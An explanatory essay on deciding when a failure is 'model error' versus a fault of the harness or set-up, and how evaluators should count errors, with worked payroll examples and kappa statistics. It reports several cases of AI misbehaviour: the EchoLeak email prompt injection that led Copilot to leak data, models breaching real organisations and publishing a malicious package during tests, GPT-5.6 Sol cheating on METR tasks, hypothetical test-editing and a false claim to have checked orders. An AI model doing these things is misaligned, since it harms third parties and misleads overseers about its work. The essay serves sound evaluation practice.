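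Nearly every pilot made such errors, so a replacement would probably make them too. Changing the cockpit is therefore more promising than retraining or replacing pilots, which could have worked if only a few had made the errors. The pilots reported only whether they had ever made such errors, so their answers do not show whether novices made more of them than veterans.

### Cause, process and consequence

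In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) suggested that people should avoid the term "human error" and instead study how human performance varies and how to control that variability. One of their complaints, which Read and colleagues discuss at length, is that people use the term for a cause, a process and a consequence. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. A manager who says human error injured the patient is naming a cause. A colleague who says the nurse made an error measuring the dose is describing a process. An official who counts every injured patient as an error is counting consequences.

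Investigators tend to stop looking once they have named human error as the cause. Read and colleagues give two examples: the inquiry into a 2013 train derailment at Santiago de Compostela in Spain, which concentrated on the driver's error, and the inquiry into the crash of Air France flight 447, which concentrated on the pilots' failure to control the aircraft. Such findings often lead to more training for individuals but no change to the surrounding conditions, which Reason compared to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp where they breed.

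When error is defined by process, someone has to say what a good process would have been. People constantly depart from procedures, usually without harm and sometimes with better results, so a departure that preceded an accident may have been ordinary. When error is defined by consequence, harm and error become the same thing. Read and colleagues criticize *To Err Is Human* for this. The report called for changes to the whole health system, but they argue that it drew attention to individual workers' performance by confusing medical harm with medical error.

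People use "model error" in the same three ways. An engineer may blame model error for a deleted database, a grader may write that the model misread a file, and a developer may report an error rate of 8%.

### The systems view

Read and colleagues prefer to treat failures as failures of the system rather than the person. They distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jumbo jet on its own is complicated, because engineers can take it apart, study the pieces and put it back together. Once people operate it, the system becomes complex, because people adapt to circumstances without seeing the whole, and a small change can have a large effect. Studying each part separately is no longer enough to explain what happens.

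On this view, an accident can happen without an underlying error. Jens Rasmussen suggested in 1997 that managers push for efficiency while workers look for ways to save effort, so normal practice gradually moves towards the limits of safety. Suppose a busy ward shortens its check of each dose from two minutes to one, and later to 30 seconds. The shorter checks do no harm for years, until two drugs arrive in similar bottles. An investigator could call the last check an error, but everyone on the ward had been checking doses the same way.

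Research on error also concentrates on front-line workers. Pilots and nurses work under detailed rules, so an investigator can easily find one that they broke. Managers and designers have more freedom, and their decisions look like trade-offs rather than errors, as when a manager cannot afford to hire another nurse. Those decisions may also date from long before the accident and have gone unrecorded. Blaming the last person to touch the system is easier and lets the organisation carry on as before.

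These figures can mislead people about remedies. America's road safety agency assigns 94% of crashes to the driver, and others have reported this as human error causing 94% of serious accidents. Read and colleagues note that people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation. But the 94% would include a driver who skids on a badly designed bend, just as an equivalent count for aircraft would include the B-17 pilots.

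### The case for keeping the word

Read and colleagues also give reasons to keep talking about error. Almost everyone understands the word, and calling an act an error signals that it was unintended, which may protect the person from unfair blame. Categories of error have helped investigators learn from accidents and near misses, and helped designers improve controls and build systems that tolerate errors. Read and colleagues would therefore still use methods that predict errors when designing equipment, though they reject human error as an explanation of accidents and prefer neutral words such as "decision" and "action".

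They describe three camps in their field. One keeps the term to learn from errors, another uses it for convenience with outsiders while looking for problems in the organisation, and a third, which they expect to grow, has given it up. The newer approaches have critics too. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticises Safety-II, which studies how work normally goes right instead of concentrating on failures.

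Most complaints about "human error" concern its use as an explanation. Massaiu's analysis of the valve separates judging that something went wrong from explaining why it happened and from assigning responsibility. An investigator who does the same can say both that a B-17 pilot moved the wrong switch and that the cockpit's design made this likely. Dropping the word "error" would not make either statement more accurate.

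The systems view also leaves open where the system ends. Read and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to draw its boundary for a particular purpose. For the B-17, the system could be the cockpit, the factory that built the plane or the air force that ordered it. An investigator can always widen the boundary and find an earlier cause, but someone eventually has to fix a specific part, such as a switch.

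Two of the objections are weaker for models than for people. Retraining does little for a pilot who already knows which switch is which, but a developer can retrain a model, which changes every copy. A pilot who takes the blame may also lose their job, whereas blaming a model punishes nobody directly. Incentives can differ too, since an airline may find it convenient to blame a pilot, while a company that sells a model may prefer to blame the harness, the prompt or the user.

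### A framework for AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from human factors to AI agents. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups.

| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding | In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, xAI's Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
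| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A customer-support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests blocks its access to the customer's orders |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | An agent overlooks a function that a website already has and builds a duplicate |

Scaffolding is the code that structures a model's inputs and outputs and connects it to tools. In an evaluation, it is part of the harness. Scaffolding can make an agent look careless. For example, if it passes on only some of a program's error messages, the agent may fail to fix a bug it never had a chance to see.

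Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but Ezell and colleagues treat them only as a category for analysis and hold that they arise from the system and its context.

The three groups point to remedies for different people. If instructions hidden in a web page hijack an agent, its developer can filter what the agent reads, and a company that uses the agent can block sites known to carry such instructions. The groups also overlap. For example, a reward function is part of the system but encodes the task's goal. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever group best helps them find a remedy. This advice is sensible for someone repairing an agent, but it makes the groups less suitable for statistics because two analysts could follow it and classify the same incident differently.

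Factors within one group can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. A user could fairly call the flattery a model error, since it came from the model whatever the user did, but the developer would still need to find out what caused it.

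Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft then fixed the vulnerability. The scaffolding had neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving, and the context included an inbox that any attacker could write to. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

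Public information is not enough to determine which of these happened. The first would be a failure of understanding and the second a failure of decision-making. To find out, investigators would need the agent's inputs and outputs, its written reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material, because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Any estimate from these databases of the share of incidents due to "model error" would therefore be mostly guesswork.

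Ezell and colleagues say that their list of factors is incomplete and that researchers still understand little about how agents fail. They do not test whether different investigators using the framework would reach the same conclusions.

### Errors between a model and its reader

The search for a faulty component can also overlook the person who reads the answer. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors arise jointly from a model that writes plausibly and a reader who judges by appearances.

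Three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two analysts also judged the answers before studying the evaluators' comments. The first round had ten questions about real events, and the evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria. The second had seven everyday problems, such as a passenger's rights after a delay. The third had six questions designed to mislead, some about things that do not exist, and the evaluators reported errors on a simpler yes-or-no form.

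The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. They also confused criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their complaint was that it lacked depth. One question in the third round was about a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI in education. The chatbot Le Chat said that UNESCO had adopted it in May 2025. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that Oliveira and colleagues considered speculation. No evaluator objected to this list.

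In other cases, evaluators reported faults that the answers did not have. A question in the first round asked which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympic Games, and one evaluator complained that the answer named only one problem. The three evaluators also disagreed about the relevance of an answer about a travel schedule, giving it the lowest, middle and highest scores.

These cases support the argument to different degrees. Le Chat's statement about the charter was false before anybody read it, just as "0 = 1" is false in Turing's example. A reader who trusts Le Chat's statement helps produce a false belief, but has no part in making the statement false. The answer about the Olympics, however, did what the question asked and seemed at fault only because the reader wanted more. An error count based on human graders therefore partly reflects what the graders wanted.

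The study is too small to show how often this happens. It used 23 questions, or 92 answers if every chatbot answered each one. All three evaluators belonged to the research team. Each round changed both the questions and the form, so either could have shifted the evaluators' judgement. Fatigue could have too, since they reported being overloaded. Nobody compared long and short versions of the same answer, which would have directly tested whether length raised the scores. The text names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, but an overview table lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two.

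### One model with two harnesses

A harness can greatly change a model's score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two results for the same model on the same day in September. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material the model can draw on as it works.

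Astra fell 37.3 points short of full marks with the Standard harness and 0.1 points short with the other. Describing the 37.3 points simply as model errors would be misleading, because the same model lost almost none of them with different software around it. But the Standard harness was not necessarily faulty. It gives every developer's model the same conditions, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. If a rival matched Astra's higher score without special support, Astra's need for that support would be a weakness of the model.

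Both the 99.9% and the 62.7% were scored by a model and harness together. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, went too far with its headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, since the harness would have scored nothing without a model.

Dividing the credit between model and harness may be impossible even with more data. Suppose an evaluator tests two models with two harnesses and gets these scores:

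| | Basic harness | Harness that manages context |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 25% |
| Newer model | 60% | 95% |

Changing both the model and the harness raises the score by 75 points, from 20% to 95%. If the evaluator changes the harness first, the new harness adds 5 points and the new model adds 70. If the evaluator changes the model first, the new model adds 40 points and the new harness adds 35. The harness therefore accounts for either 5 or 35 points depending on the order, which is what systems researchers mean when they say that results come from interactions. Averaging the two gives 20 points, but that is a convention for sharing credit rather than a finding about the harness.

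The evaluator can still report all four scores, and a reader can choose the relevant one. A company that will run the newer model with context management should look at the 95%. Someone comparing the models should keep the harness the same, though a shared harness may suit one model better than the other. Here, the newer model leads by 40 points with one harness and by 70 with the other.

### Tests that reached real organisations

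The question of blame is more serious when a test causes harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 also released a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

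The misconfiguration belongs to the set-up. People had built tests in which a model could reach real organisations, and proper isolation would have prevented the harm whatever the model did. The models carried out the breaches. The instructions in a cybersecurity test may require a model to break into a system, so the attack itself need not be an error. Attacking real organisations was the error, judged by the testers' intentions.

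Whether that error was also the model's depends on the evidence the model had. Suppose the instructions describe every reachable machine as part of an exercise, and nothing on the machines suggests otherwise. If the model attacks a real company, it has followed its instructions as far as it could tell. If it finds customer records and the company's name but continues, it has ignored evidence that a careful human tester would probably have acted on. An evaluator could test whether this evidence affects the model by recreating the incident in an isolated environment, with and without the records and name. If the model attacks equally often in both versions, the evidence is making no difference to its behaviour.

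Repairing the isolation would stop the harm but wouldn't settle whether the error belongs to the model or the system around it. A model that ignores signs of a real target would also ignore them in a sealed test, where nobody outside would notice. Outcome bias may also lead investigators to judge the model more harshly for the breaches than for the same behaviour in a sealed test. The developer needs to correct that behaviour whether or not it causes a breach, and to fix the isolation even if the model behaved reasonably.

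### When "model error" is a fair label

The wartime studies suggest a way to decide whether the model or the set-up is at fault. Pilots' errors continued when different pilots used the same controls, and virtually disappeared when the controls changed. An evaluator can similarly keep the set-up and replace the model with another capable model, or with a person who receives the same information and tools. The evaluator can also keep the model and fix the suspected fault in the set-up.

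It is fair to call a failure a "model error" if it continues when the system around the model works properly and another capable model avoids it, assuming that the test itself is not faulty. The label is unfair if every substitute model fails too and repairing the system solves the problem. For example, the customer-support agent could not reach the order history, and no model could have given personal advice without it. But suppose the agent received a message that its request had failed, and still told the customer that it had checked the orders. The limit on requests explains why the agent lacked the information, but it does not explain the false statement, which the model had the evidence to avoid.

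Substituting another model is less decisive when every available model fails, because the models may all share a weakness. If every current model invents a citation, for example, the answer is still wrong, and a person with the same information may be the better comparison.

Sometimes changing either the model or the system around it is enough to fix an error. For example, a model may fail on an ambiguous instruction that a better model would understand, but succeed when the instruction is clearer. Neither the model nor the instruction is then the sole source of the failure. An evaluator could accurately report that this model failed with this instruction, and the people responsible could fix whichever is easier to change. That will often be the instruction, although a developer whose users write thousands of ambiguous instructions a day has good reason to improve the model.

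## How evaluators can define and count errors

Asking whether an error belongs to the model or the system around it assumes that someone has already counted it as an error. Two evaluators can examine the same runs and report different error rates because they count different things. A procedure with seven steps, most of which come before the test, prevents much of this confusion:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation, which determines the errors that matter.
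2. Choose the unit to count: an output, a step or a whole run. The same behaviour can give an error rate of 1% or 18%, depending on the unit.
3. Name the standard of correctness and say whose it is, since developers, companies and users may want different things.
4. Set tolerances and severity weights before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favoured model.
5. Decide how to mark cheating, refusals, abstentions, impossible tasks and runs with a broken grader. These decisions can change a result more than twentyfold.
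6. Have two graders mark a sample of the runs independently. If they often disagree, the error rate depends on who did the marking.
7. Report separate counts, because different kinds of error can cancel out in a total.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can fix bugs in its payroll software. It gives the model 100 tasks, runs each one once and marks the results with automated tests. (Repeating the tasks would also show which failures recur.)

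### Purpose, unit and standard

If programmers will review every fix, the company can tolerate a fair number of failed attempts, because each one only costs a reviewer some time. If the fixes will go straight into use, hidden faults matter more, because they may change people's pay. In its guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The underlying advice is older. Michael Hind of IBM Research told a 2021 workshop that evaluators need to know who will use their results, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

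The number of errors depends on the unit being counted, because a single failed run can contain many wrong steps. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". An evaluator who counts steps would record 27 errors, while one who counts runs would record one. Dong and colleagues classify each failed run by the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful, so they count this run once. Someone who pays for every click might prefer to count steps.

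The error rate also depends on the unit counted. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of getting each step wrong, about 18% of 20-step runs will contain at least one wrong step (1 − 0.99²⁰). Some of those runs may still succeed, because the agent can notice a wrong step and correct it. Similarly, a biography with 40 statements, three of them false, can be counted as one wrong answer out of one or as three wrong statements out of 40.

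The payroll company has at least three possible standards: the automated tests, its written rules, and the intentions of the payroll staff who asked for the fixes. The written rules consist of the task descriptions, a ban on editing the tests, and permission to report that a task is impossible. To use the staff's intentions fairly, the company should ask them to write down what they need from each fix before they see the model's work. Otherwise they may think of a new requirement whenever they dislike a result.

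### Tolerances and weights

Suppose one task is to cut the time to produce the payslips to two minutes, and the timing varies by three seconds between identical runs. A fix timed at 2:01 may be no worse than one timed at 1:59, so the company might accept anything up to 2:03. The right tolerance depends on how the result is used as well as how much the measurement varies. Three seconds make no difference to the staff, but a one-cent tax error for each of 10,000 employees might matter.

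Severity weights should reflect how much harm an error causes. When a fix fails the tests, the programmers can see that the bug is still there. If the model edits a test to accept a wrong total, the programmers get no warning, and the company may pay people the wrong amount. The company might therefore give a failed fix 1 point and an edited test 5.

Under these weights, a model with 15 failed fixes and 10 edited tests gets 65 penalty points, while one with 23 failed fixes and 2 edited tests gets 33. Both made 25 errors. If an edited test added 2 points instead of 5, the totals would be much closer, at 35 and 27. A report should also give the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

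### Partial credit

An evaluator who counts whole runs must also decide whether to give credit for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with evidence from several applications. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld marked each task as passed or failed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) calls this too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that does nothing useful gets the same score as one that misses only a final check. The new benchmark therefore averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and reports two scores.

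*RSIAgent* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. Each task *i* has a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, and there are *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *s_N*) / *N*

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

The two scores can rank models differently. The first three results below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the last comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model trained to operate computers.

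| Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 but earned slightly more partial credit. Qwen-CUA-Max scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on completed tasks but lower on partial credit. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. One task out of 108 is worth 0.9 points, so the binary scores of Qwen-CUA-Max and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by less than one task. *RSIAgent* reports results for an offline subset of 82 tasks, which are not directly comparable with results for all 108.

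Small faults also accumulate over a long task. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints with probability 0.97, independently of the others, its average partial score would be 97%, but it would complete only about 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷).

The binary score suits someone who will use the result without checking it. An expense claim with the wrong bank account is useless even if the other 26 details are right. Partial credit suits a developer who wants to measure progress, or an employee who will finish the work. It is informative only if the checkpoints reward real progress. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checked only the places along the route, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. The benchmark's designers looked for such loopholes, and for checks that penalised harmless differences in format.

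### Rules for unusual runs

Some runs are neither ordinary successes nor ordinary failures. The payroll company could adopt these rules:

- A run in which the model edits the tests is an error, even if it passes.
- A refusal to fix an ordinary bug is a failure, but the company counts it separately from failed fixes. (In a safety test, refusing a harmful request may be the correct response.)
- A correct report that a task is impossible is a success. A false report is an error, or the model could avoid every difficult task by calling it impossible.
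- If the tests reject a valid fix, a reviewer's verdict replaces theirs. The company corrects the same test for every model it compares.
- If the records do not show what happened, the run is "unclear".

Dong and colleagues used a similar scheme to check 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had recorded as failures. They found 122 genuine failures, 16 correct results that the grader had rejected, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases. The verdicts were wrong for the rejected correct results and the broken tasks, which together made up 15.3% of the runs. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five books a task asked for but was marked as failing. Another task asked for a laptop's battery percentage on a test machine that had no battery information.

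Two AI models judged the 150 runs with and without screenshots. Without the screenshots, one judge changed 12 verdicts and the other 13, and both found fewer correct results among the runs recorded as failures. An evaluator who keeps only the text of a run may therefore be unable to apply these rules accurately.

### Scoring an answer of "I don't know"

Abstentions need their own scoring rule, because the usual rule encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and every other response earns 0, guessing can only raise a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models learn from such scoring to state plausible falsehoods when uncertain. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit.

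They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the target. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

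Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 35.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 15 |

Model A scores higher only if wrong answers are not penalised. The table assumes that both models give the same answers whatever the target, which would be a weakness in the models. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the target so that a model can guess freely at 0 and become more cautious at 0.9. Evaluators can then check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should across several targets.

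Training with a fixed penalty does not teach this flexibility, because a penalty of *λ* points corresponds to a single confidence threshold of *λ*/(1 + *λ*), according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 3 gives 0.75. One earlier method therefore trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper reports competitive results for a method that lets the user control the confidence target.

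The payroll company could apply the same rule to its bugs by letting the model return a task to a programmer. If a wrong fix costs three times as much as a right one saves, and returning the task costs nothing extra, the target should be 0.75. The costs will differ from bug to bug. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties based on real harm would be better but consider them impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their scheme also penalizes every wrong answer equally, and it cannot detect an error that depends on something the user left out. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

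### One hundred coding runs

Suppose the payroll company has run its 100 tasks, and reviewers have examined every result.

| What happened | Runs | Automated tests | Written rules | User's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fix | 60 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Passed because the model edited the tests, against its instructions | 10 | Correct | Error | Error |
| Passed and did the written task, but missed an unstated need | 5 | Correct | Correct | Error |
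| Failed fix | 15 | Error | Error | Error |
| Valid fix that the tests rejected | 4 | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Correct report that the task was impossible | 6 | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Total errors | | 25 | 25 | 30 |

The tests and the written rules both give an error rate of 25%, but they agree on only 15 errors. The tests wrongly fail ten good runs (four valid fixes and six correct reports) and wrongly pass the ten runs in which the model edited the tests. These mistakes cancel out in the total, so a manager who compared only the two rates would conclude that the tests were accurate, even though they marked 20 of the 100 runs wrongly by the company's rules.

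Correcting only some of the wrong verdicts can make the total error count less accurate. Suppose an auditor examines only the 25 runs that failed the tests and corrects the ten wrong verdicts among them. The measured error rate then falls from 25% to 15%, even though the correct figure under the written rules is still 25%. Each correction was right, but the auditor never checked the runs that passed, which contain ten errors the tests missed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their audit.

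A developer who looks only at the tests might also reject a better model. If a new version of the model stopped editing tests and failed those ten tasks instead, the tests would show 35 errors rather than 25. Under the written rules, the error count would stay at 25. With a weight of 5 for each edited test and 1 for each failed fix, the penalty would fall from 65 points to 25.

Judging the runs by the user's intention adds five errors to the count. Suppose that in one of these runs the model corrected the overtime calculation as instructed, but its fix changed the layout of a report that the accounts department copies into a spreadsheet. Nobody had mentioned the report. The result is a failure for the accounts department, but the model is to blame only if it had evidence that the layout mattered, such as a comment in the code. Otherwise, the company should probably improve the task description.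 Either way, the five runs belong in the evaluation report because they show how often following the written task was not enough to meet the user's intention.

How evaluators treat cheating also affects the score. Under the written rules, 75 of the 100 runs succeeded. If the company discarded the ten runs with edited tests, the success rate would be 75 out of 90, or 83%. If it counted them as successes, the rate would be 85%.

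### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had a much more extreme version of this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

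| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, which is METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording may affect how often a model cheats.

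The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty. Under the standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. The interval describes how much the estimate might vary if that rule for cheating is right, but not how much it would change under another rule. Someone who read only this estimate and its interval would greatly underestimate how uncertain the result was.

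Each way of treating the runs depends on a different assumption. An evaluator who counts cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved those tasks honestly, which the runs do not show. An evaluator who discards the runs assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than the rest, but a model may cheat most on tasks it cannot solve. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the evaluator wants to know what the model accomplished within the rules, but the resulting score may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

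METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

Rerunning the tasks without the loopholes would provide better evidence than choosing between the three rules. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found cheating in its own tests of agents, and NIST advises evaluators to close such loopholes and state clear rules in the prompt. It also recommends using AI tools to review transcripts, because checking a few by hand may miss infrequent cheating. For example, if a model cheats in 2% of runs, an evaluator who reads 20 random transcripts has a 67% chance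 of seeing no cheating (0.98²⁰).

### Agreement between graders

Even clear rules require judgement, so an evaluator should check whether two graders apply them the same way. The graders should work separately, without knowing which model produced a run or whether it passed the tests. Their sample should include both passed and failed runs.

Suppose two graders mark 100 runs:

| | Second grader: error | Second grader: no error | Total |
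|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: error | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First grader: no error | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 85 runs, but they would have agreed on many by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The first grader finds errors in 30% of runs and the second in 25%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would find an error in 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%, of runs, and neither would in 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%. They would therefore agree on 60% of runs by chance.

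kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the graders achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa also shows the problem with the payroll company's tests, which can't be seen from the error rates because the tests and the written rules both find errors in 25% of runs. They agree on 80 of the 100 runs, but with those error rates they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.47.

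Kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if the graders almost always agree. Suppose that out of 100 runs, both graders find an error in 1, each finds an error in 2 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of the runs, but kappa is only 0.31, because two graders who each accept 97% of runs would agree on about 94% by chance. An evaluator should therefore report both figures.

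Dong and colleagues used two AI judges, which agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. Two groups of people marked 104 of the runs and agreed on 85.6%, with a kappa of 0.59. This sample was harder because it included every run on which the AI judges had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. On these 104 runs, the share of benchmark verdicts that a grader considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI judge to 20.2% for one of the human groups, so a study with only one grader could have reported either figure.

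Agreement was lower, with a kappa of only 0.41, when the AI judges classified why an agent had failed, for example through bad planning or a failure to check its work. An evaluator can therefore trust the number of failures more than a breakdown of their causes.

The most useful next step is to read the runs on which the graders disagree, because kappa does not show which grader is right. If 12 of the 15 disagreements concern the same rule, the evaluator should clarify that rule and have both graders mark the affected runs again. If the graders understand the rule the same way but still disagree about a few cases, a third grader can decide them, or the evaluator can report them as disputed.

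### Reporting the counts

The payroll company could report that, under its written rules, 75 of the 100 runs succeeded, including six in which the model correctly reported that the task was impossible. In the other 25, the model failed openly 15 times and edited the tests ten times. Five of the 75 successes missed a need that the task description left out. The automated tests gave the wrong result for 20 runs. From this summary, a manager who wants to use the model's fixes without review can see that the main danger is the model editing tests, and a developer can tell that the tests need repair.

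The company should also report how much chance could affect the results. For 25 errors in 100 independent runs, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 18% to 34%. The interval applies to similar tasks judged by the same rules, so it does not account for the five additional errors found when the runs are judged by the user's intention. Benchmarks with repeated runs and groups of related questions need more complex methods. NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It reports that in many cases these methods quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

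### Guidance from evaluation bodies

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this procedure. NAAIMES tells evaluators to begin with the purpose, then define exactly what they want to measure. It also advises them to compare automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests measuring agreement between several graders.

NAAIMES discusses cheating and refusals mainly as problems to find while debugging an evaluation, whereas the procedure above requires a scoring rule for them before the test. The rule should come first because an evaluator who had already seen the estimates of 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol could choose a rule to get the estimate they wanted.

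NAAIMES also allows evaluators to revise a marking scheme after seeing early outputs. This is mostly compatible with fixing the rules in advance, because evaluators divide the tasks. They explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks and adjust their methods on another set, typically 70–80% of the total. They use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The payroll company could refine its rules on 75 tasks and then apply them unchanged to the other 25. But an error rate estimated from 25 tasks would be much less precise than one from all 100, so the company would do better to write more tasks.

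The guide covers automated tests of models but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes evaluations of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers agents as well as language models. One of the draft's three main sections deals with analysing and reporting results. Both guides are voluntary.

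Other guidance focuses on transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says that the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly supplements pass rates with transcript analysis, partly because a pass rate alone does not show whether more work on the agent would enable it to solve more tasks. NIST encourages evaluators reporting results for agents to explain how they reviewed the transcripts. This explanation would be a useful addition to the final step of the procedure, because a report of ten edited tests is more informative if readers know whether somebody checked all 100 runs or only 20.

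The guidance also differs on whose standard counts. According to NIST, tasks and scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent. That standard would count the ten edited tests as errors, because the company's evaluators had forbidden such edits. But it would not necessarily count the five fixes that followed the written task and still failed the people who had asked for them. An evaluator who wants to count those fixes as errors has to find out what the users need and record it separately from what the task says.
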